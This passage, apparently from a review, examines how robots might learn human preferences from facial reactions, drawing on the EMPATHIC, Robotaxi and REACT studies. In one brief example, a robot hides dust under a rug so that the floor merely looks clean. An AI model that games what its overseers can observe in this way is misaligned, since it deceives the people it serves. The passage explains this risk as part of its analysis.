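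Candon and colleagues recorded video of the pizza sessions. If the participants' faces are visible and their consent covers this use, researchers could check without a new experiment whether adding a facial term to the analysis reduces the error in the weights.

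## What reactions cannot settle

Better cameras and extra kinds of feedback would make it easier to infer what an observer wants, but some uncertainty would remain even if software measured her facial movements perfectly. Her frown may not mean disapproval, or she may disapprove of something other than the robot. Even a complete and correct list of the events she liked and disliked would fit more than one reward function.

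### Ambiguous expressions

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face. It reviewed the evidence for the common belief that each emotion has its own expression. The review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*.

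Barrett estimated in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019) that angry people scowl about 25% of the time. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* puts the figure at about 35% for people in urban cultures, including partial scowls. Barrett and colleagues point out that people also scowl when they are confused or concentrating.

Suppose an observer is angry with a robot 5% of the time and scowls during 30% of those moments, but also scowls during 5% of all other moments because she is concentrating. Then only 24% of her scowls would express anger at the robot.

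Smiles can be just as misleading. Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, recorded people acting out frustration and delight, then provoked the real emotions. According to MIT News, the frustrating task was a detailed online form that deleted people's answers when they pressed "submit". About 90% of them smiled, although 90% had not smiled when acting out frustration. A robot designed to treat smiles as praise could lose someone's work, get a smile, and learn to do it again.

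Even trained actors don't use one facial expression per emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analyses photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 categories of emotion, only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. The emotions viewers attributed to the actors also depended on whether the viewers knew the scenario.

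Some psychologists doubt that expressions are mainly signs of emotion. Cui and colleagues cite Crivelli and Fridlund's *Facial displays are tools for social influence* (2018), among other works, for the view that people also use their faces to manage social interactions and signal what they may do next. On this view, an observer who smiles after a robot drops a spoon may be encouraging it to try again. The smile is useful evidence of what the observer wants, but a mapping that treats it as a score for the last action would count the dropped spoon as a success.

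Other researchers defend a more regular link between emotions and faces. As Barrett and colleagues describe the basic-emotion approach, its supporters hold that each emotion has a typical set of facial movements and that real expressions vary around it. They attribute larger departures, such as smiling in anger, to separate causes like social rules about what people may show. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports evidence of regularity from 45,231 videos of people's reactions in an experiment across North America, Europe and Japan. The study identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences. The researchers averaged measurements over each whole video to find the facial movements behind each dimension, so their results are better evidence of broad patterns than of what a single brief frown means.

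EMPATHIC doesn't depend on the outcome of this argument, because its reaction mapping never has to name an emotion. It needs only a better-than-chance statistical link between reactions and rewards, since it can combine many weak reactions into a confident belief. Movement may also settle some cases that look ambiguous in a still image. Hoque and colleagues report that people who watched the videos of frustrated smiles classified them less accurately than chance, but software that analysed how the smiles developed over time distinguished frustrated from delighted smiles with 92% accuracy. The software had only two situations to choose between, which is easier than interpreting a smile in everyday life.

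The weakness of this reply is that a statistical link can change with the setting. Suppose people in the training data frowned after 30% of losses and 10% of gains, so the mapping treats each frown as favouring a loss by 3 to 1. A cook who watches the robot while chopping vegetables reacts to it in the same way, but also frowns with concentration 30% of the time, whatever the robot does. She therefore frowns after 51% of losses and 37% of gains, so each frown favours a loss by only 1.4 to 1. After five independent frowns at the same kind of event, the mapping would favour a loss by 243 to 1, when the evidence supports only about 5 to 1.

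Here the cook's concentration only makes the robot overconfident. But if she concentrated harder whenever the robot did something useful and complicated, such as carving a chicken beside her, the robot would wrongly infer from her frowns that carving is undesirable, and watching her for longer would not correct the mistake.

Culture may also change the link. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza, a semi-nomadic people in northern Tanzania. The study tested how people interpret facial expressions, not how they make them, so it bears most directly on the annotators who labelled EMPATHIC's gestures as positive or negative. Annotators from elsewhere might have chosen different labels. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) also argue, in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, that people express emotions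 with their whole bodies, not just their faces. For example, someone who smiles while stepping away from a robot arm is probably not pleased with it.

### Finding the cause of a reaction

A robot that correctly recognises displeasure still has to find out what caused it. In *Context2*, Candon and Vázquez give the example of a robot helping someone prepare a meal. Her smile may mean that she is happy with the help if the robot has just handed her a spoon, or that she feels awkward if it is only watching her. They also cite earlier research in which people commonly smiled or laughed when a robot did something unexpected.

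Shutter, the robot photographer in the REACT recordings, sometimes told people to smile before it took their picture. A smile after that instruction shows that the person was willing to cooperate, but not that they liked the robot's choice of pose.

People's opinions of a robot can also depend on things the robot didn't do. In Candon's study of people playing Space Invaders with a Nao robot, participants explained why they had pressed the feedback keys, and four volunteered that they had praised the robot for outplaying them. One looked over, saw that the robot had destroyed more enemies than she had, and rewarded it. A stronger player might not have rewarded the same performance. Thirty percent of participants said they sometimes gave feedback at random.

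The wording of the robot's requests also affected players' opinions of it. During some games the robot reminded players to give feedback, either to help the team or to help the robot. Players who heard the team version rated their liking of the robot's behaviour at 5.96 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.47 for the others, and found the robot less annoying, although it used the same playing strategies with both groups. If facial reactions follow such opinions, a mapping that leaves out the conversation would wrongly attribute the effect of the wording to the robot's play.

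Reactions to things other than the robot do little lasting harm to the learned reward function if they are equally common whatever the robot does. A door that slams at random, for example, startles people after good and bad actions alike. These reactions are a problem when their causes coincide with particular actions, as when a robot helps people who are struggling and their faces show frustration with the task.

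Suppose a player is losing half the time. She frowns during 40% of the moments when she is losing and 10% of the others, and the robot's help has no effect on her face. The robot helps during 80% of the moments when she is losing and 20% of the others. She will frown during 34% of the moments with help and 16% of those without it. A robot that ignored her score would infer that she dislikes being helped.

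The robot could avoid this mistake by comparing moments when she was doing equally badly with and without help. It could also choose at random when to help, which would make frowns equally common (25%) in both conditions. But random help means leaving someone to struggle for the sake of a cleaner measurement, and few people would accept that from a robot meant to stop a pan boiling over.

Candon and Vázquez propose learning a reward function that uses the state of the environment, the robot and the person, along with what the person was doing, to estimate how positively the person perceived the robot's action. Candon later found that using game data improved predictions of which partner people preferred, which supports this approach. However, the person's state also includes her thoughts. Game data can show events such as losing a life, but it can't show that she just remembered an unanswered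 email.

### Value and surprise

An observer's reactions depend on what she expected as well as on what she values. She may therefore smile at a trivial novelty but not at something she cares about more.

In the simplest model of this effect, the strength of a reaction is the value of what happened minus the value the observer expected. Suppose a household robot waters the plants every morning, which is worth 6 to its owner, and one day folds a blanket for the first time, which is worth 1. She was certain it would water the plants, so her reaction to that is 6 - 6 = 0. She didn't expect it to fold the blanket, so her reaction to that is 1 - 0 = 1. A mapping that treats reactions as values would rank folding blankets above watering plants.

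If the robot failed to do the watering, her reaction would be 0 - 6 = -6, which would reveal the watering's value. But EMPATHIC's ranking method matches reactions to events, and a failure to water isn't an event. The method might instead link her reaction to whatever the robot was doing when she noticed the dry soil.

EMPATHIC's model leaves out observers' expectations, but this was less of a problem in the experiment by Cui and colleagues than it would be in a home. The bus chose its next target at random, so observers could not count on it to pick up a passenger, and good events remained at least partly surprising. A robot that has become reliable does not surprise observers in this way when it does well.

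The robot could try to account for what the observer expects. If she thinks an event of value v will happen with probability p, her reaction when it does happen is (1 - p)v, so the robot can estimate the value by dividing her reaction by 1 - p. It could estimate p from its own record of how often it has done the task. But the estimated value becomes less accurate as the robot becomes more dependable. When p is 0.9, an event worth 6 produces a reaction of only 0.6. If the software's measurement could be 0.3 too high or too low, the estimated value could be anywhere from 3 to 9. When p is 1, the reaction is zero whatever the event is worth, so the robot cannot estimate the value from it.

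According to *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019), appraisal theories of emotion hold that particular judgements about an event directly produce particular elements of an expression. If one element followed from the judgement that an event was unexpected and another from the judgement that it was welcome, software could in principle measure the two separately, though it could measure neither in an observer whose face didn't move.

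Software that learns from explicit feedback faces a similar problem. Candon and colleagues point to COACH, an algorithm that accounts for feedback that depends on the agent's current behaviour, so people can stop praising an action once it has become routine. A comparable method for faces would interpret a reaction as a comparison of the robot's behaviour with its usual standard. Cui and colleagues tried to train a mapping to predict such a comparison in Robotaxi, but did not succeed.

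### Reactions that fade

Reactions may change over time because of expectations, boredom or fatigue. Most systems that interpret faces analyse single frames or short windows, so they don't account for these changes. Candon and colleagues used the two REACT datasets to check whether people stay equally expressive during a longer session with a robot.

In REACT-Nao, 72 people each played six games of Space Invaders with the robot. The robot stayed on its own side of the screen in games 1 and 2. In games 3 and 4 it came over to help three times per game, and in games 5 and 6 it came over once, after clearing its own side. Candon and colleagues measured expressiveness by adding up the intensities of all the participant's facial action units during each visit.

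Expressiveness was significantly higher during every visit in games 3 and 4 than during those in games 5 and 6. This doesn't show that people had become used to the robot, because everyone saw the strategies in the same order and the late visits in games 5 and 6 were a different kind of help. A player who has nearly finished a game may also have less to react to. Comparing the first visit of game 3 with the last visit of game 4 is fairer, because the robot followed the same strategy in both games, and reactions dropped significantly between those two visits.

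The reminders to give feedback complicate even this comparison, because they also came in games 3 and 4, and some players heard them just before the robot tried its new behaviour. According to Candon's dissertation, players pressed the feedback keys less often after the reminder in game 4 than after the one in game 3, so they may have become used to the reminders as well as to the visits.

REACT-Shutter contains recordings of 40 people, each of whom posed for six photographs. The robot chose its 24 actions, four for each photograph, at random with fixed weights, so the type of action was much less correlated with its place in the session than it was in the game. People became slightly less expressive over the session, and this decline was statistically significant in all four summary statistics that Candon and colleagues tried. But the correlations were low, so the number of actions a person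 had already seen explained little of how expressive she was.

However, within each set of four actions, people tended to become more expressive as the photograph approached, so a correction that assumed a steady decline would be wrong in the short term. The total also combines all facial movements, so neither dataset shows whether approval fades faster than disapproval. Several participants talked during the sessions, so some of the movements may not have been reactions.

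The effect could be much larger for a robot that stays in someone's home, but these studies did not measure it, and their longest sessions lasted about an hour. Suppose a new owner tips her head by an average of 6° after an action she likes and 2° after one she dislikes, with both sets of movements following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3°. A mapping trained on these reactions treats a movement of 4° as neutral and one of 6° as favouring approval by 2.4 to 1.

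A year later, all her movements are half as large. She nods by 3° at an action she likes as much as ever, but under the mapping this nod favours disapproval by 1.6 to 1. Ten such nods, counted as independent evidence, would favour disapproval by about 85 to 1, and the robot would stop doing something its owner likes.

Dividing each movement by the owner's recent average only partly solves the problem, because the average also depends on how well the robot behaves. Suppose she liked half of its actions when it was new, and her average movement was 4°. Now she likes 90% of them, and the average is 2.8°. Her 3° nod is 1.07 times this average, which is equivalent to about 4.3° on the original scale and favours approval by only 1.1 to 1. The correction stops the robot from drawing the wrong conclusion but gives it very little evidence that she approves. Occasionally asking the owner for an explicit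 opinion would be more reliable, because each answer would provide a fresh example of what her approval looks like.

### Paid and personal preferences

Cui and colleagues wrote Robotaxi's reward function themselves and used payment to make their observers want the game's rewards. EMPATHIC therefore recovered a reward function that the researchers already knew. A household robot would need to discover wishes that nobody had specified in advance.

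The observers' pay also gave all 17 of them the same reward function, so the study did not test whether the mapping could distinguish someone who wanted roadblocks removed from someone who wanted them left alone. In a home, such differences are the main reason to learn from reactions, because if everyone wanted the same thing, the manufacturer could program it in advance.

Money may also produce clearer reactions than everyday preferences do. Most people will notice losing $5, but someone who likes mugs with their handles to the right may not react visibly when a robot turns them to the left, and might just turn them back later. The friends in EMPATHIC's live test received no money, but they still knew from the rules of the game what counted as success.

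An official score can be a poor measure of what people want. In the Space Invaders study, the computer-controlled partner helped the player score points by shooting enemies on her side of the screen. But Candon and Vázquez found that this help didn't necessarily lead players to rate the partner as helpful or to like its behaviour. If researchers had labelled every such shot as a reward, as Cui and colleagues labelled every pickup, they would have trained their mapping on wrong labels for many of the players.

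The studies of people's own opinions about game partners, a robot photographer and computer-generated images suggest that reactions contain a little information about personal taste. These studies differ from EMPATHIC in too many ways to show whether pay makes reactions easier to interpret.

Testing whether a system has learned someone's preferences is hard because there is no objective measure to check the result against. Barrett and colleagues describe the same problem in research on emotion, where no objective measurement reliably identifies an instance of anger, so scientists have to rely on participants' reports or on their own judgement of what a situation should make people feel. Researchers can ask people what they want from a robot, but the answers may be incomplete or may change once people see it at work.

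Researchers could still test this directly by asking participants to rank several ways of loading a dishwasher, recording their reactions to a robot that used each one, and comparing the inferred ranking with the stated one. Participants who disagreed with one another would be especially useful, because a mapping that had learned only what most people like would infer the wrong rankings for the minority.

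### Rankings, trade-offs and delayed effects

The Robotaxi program starts with the values +6, -1 and -5 and uses reactions only to match them to objects. Without those values, it could only rank the objects, and a ranking doesn't determine what the bus should do when a good event comes with a bad one.

Suppose the only route to a passenger goes through a roadblock. The table compares the game's rewards with those of an imaginary observer who cares less about passengers and more about roadblocks.

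| | Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | Passenger reached through one roadblock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game's rewards | +6 | -1 | -5 | +5 |
| Imaginary observer | +1 | -2 | -5 | -1 |

Both rows rank the objects in the same order, so a program that inferred this order would get a perfect Kendall's tau of 1 in either case. But the bus should take the route under the game's rewards and avoid it under the imaginary observer's.

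The strength of a reaction can't reliably supply the missing numbers, because it may not reflect the size of the gain or loss. In Robotaxi, the reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 looked very similar. Even if they had differed, an intense frown from a very expressive person might indicate a smaller loss than a slight frown from a reserved one.

A robot could learn about trade-offs from people's reactions to combinations of outcomes. If an observer approves when the bus hits five roadblocks on the way to a passenger but disapproves when it hits seven, a passenger is worth between five and seven roadblocks to her. This requires a mapping that can identify where approval turns into disapproval, and the scores for the can-sorting arm did not show this. The robot would also have to repeatedly do things people dislike to learn how much they dislike them.

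Reactions are least informative about consequences that come later. Cui and colleagues point out that the agent's actions in Robotaxi have no large long-term effects, so an observer who sees a pickup has seen nearly everything that matters about it. Suppose instead that a kitchen robot scours a non-stick pan with steel wool. Its owner smiles at the shiny pan, but a month later she frowns when her eggs stick to the damaged coating. EMPATHIC's window closes 3.6 seconds after an event, so the smile would count in favour of using steel wool, and the frown would count against whatever the robot was doing just before she frowned.

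Cui and colleagues suggest designing tasks to test whether facial reactions can predict long-term returns. This could work when the observer foresees the consequences. An experienced cook, for example, would wince as soon as she saw the robot take steel wool to a pan. An observer who knew less about pans than the robot could not give it this warning.

The observer also has to see what the robot does. If the robot sweeps dust under the rug while she is out, she will smile at the floor just as she would if the dust were gone. A reward function that rewards a clean floor and one that rewards a floor that looks clean predict the same reactions, so her smiles cannot distinguish them. She would have to lift the rug, or the robot would need evidence other than her face, such as an instruction to put the dust in the bin.

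Finally, the value of an event may depend on what came before it. Cui and colleagues' general definition of the problem allows for this, because the observer may judge an action using everything she remembers, but their six candidate reward functions for Robotaxi give each type of object a single fixed value. If a robot used fixed values like these to decide when to make coffee for an owner who wants exactly three cups, it might infer from her reaction to the first cup that coffee is good and from her reaction to the fourth that it is bad. No single fixed value could represent her preference.

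### Performing for the robot

People who know that a robot learns from their faces may start to make expressions deliberately, which can help. An owner who nods clearly when the robot gets something right is giving explicit feedback, and Hoque and colleagues found that software classified acted expressions much more easily than natural ones.

A mapping trained on spontaneous reactions may misinterpret a performance, though. Most people in their study smiled when they were really frustrated but not when they were pretending to be. If a mapping has learned that a certain kind of smile often follows a loss, someone who acts frustrated without smiling leaves out one of the signs it uses. A mapping trained on performances may instead treat a really frustrated person's smile as praise. Candon also warns that asking people to be expressive can tire them. Once they stop performing, a robot that relies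 on exaggerated nods may interpret an ordinary face as indifference.

Politeness can distort reactions too. In the Nao study, where players knew that they were teaching the robot, 83.5% of their key presses were positive. Praise is weaker evidence when people give it freely. Suppose that when a person gives feedback, she praises 95% of good actions and 70% of bad ones, and criticises the rest. Her praise is then only about 1.4 times as likely after a good action as after a bad one, while her criticism is 6 times as likely after a bad action as after a good one. A robot that gave equal weight to both would become too confident that she was satisfied. If people are as polite with their faces as with their keys, the robot should give less weight to smiles too.

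Deliberate reactions cause the most trouble when several people share a robot. Suppose one partner values music in the kitchen at +2, the other values it at -1, and the robot adds up their reactions. If both react honestly, the total is +1 and the robot plays the music. If the second partner scowls as though she valued it at -4, the total is -2 and the robot turns it off. The first partner can respond by beaming at every song. Soon both use their strongest expressions for everything, and the robot can no longer infer who cares more.

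The robot could count only whether each reaction was positive or negative, ignoring its strength. Exaggerating would then gain nothing, but the vote on the music would end in a tie even though one partner cares twice as much as the other. Neither rule would stop someone from smiling at a song she dislikes to get her way later. The couple might do better to tell the robot what they have agreed on.
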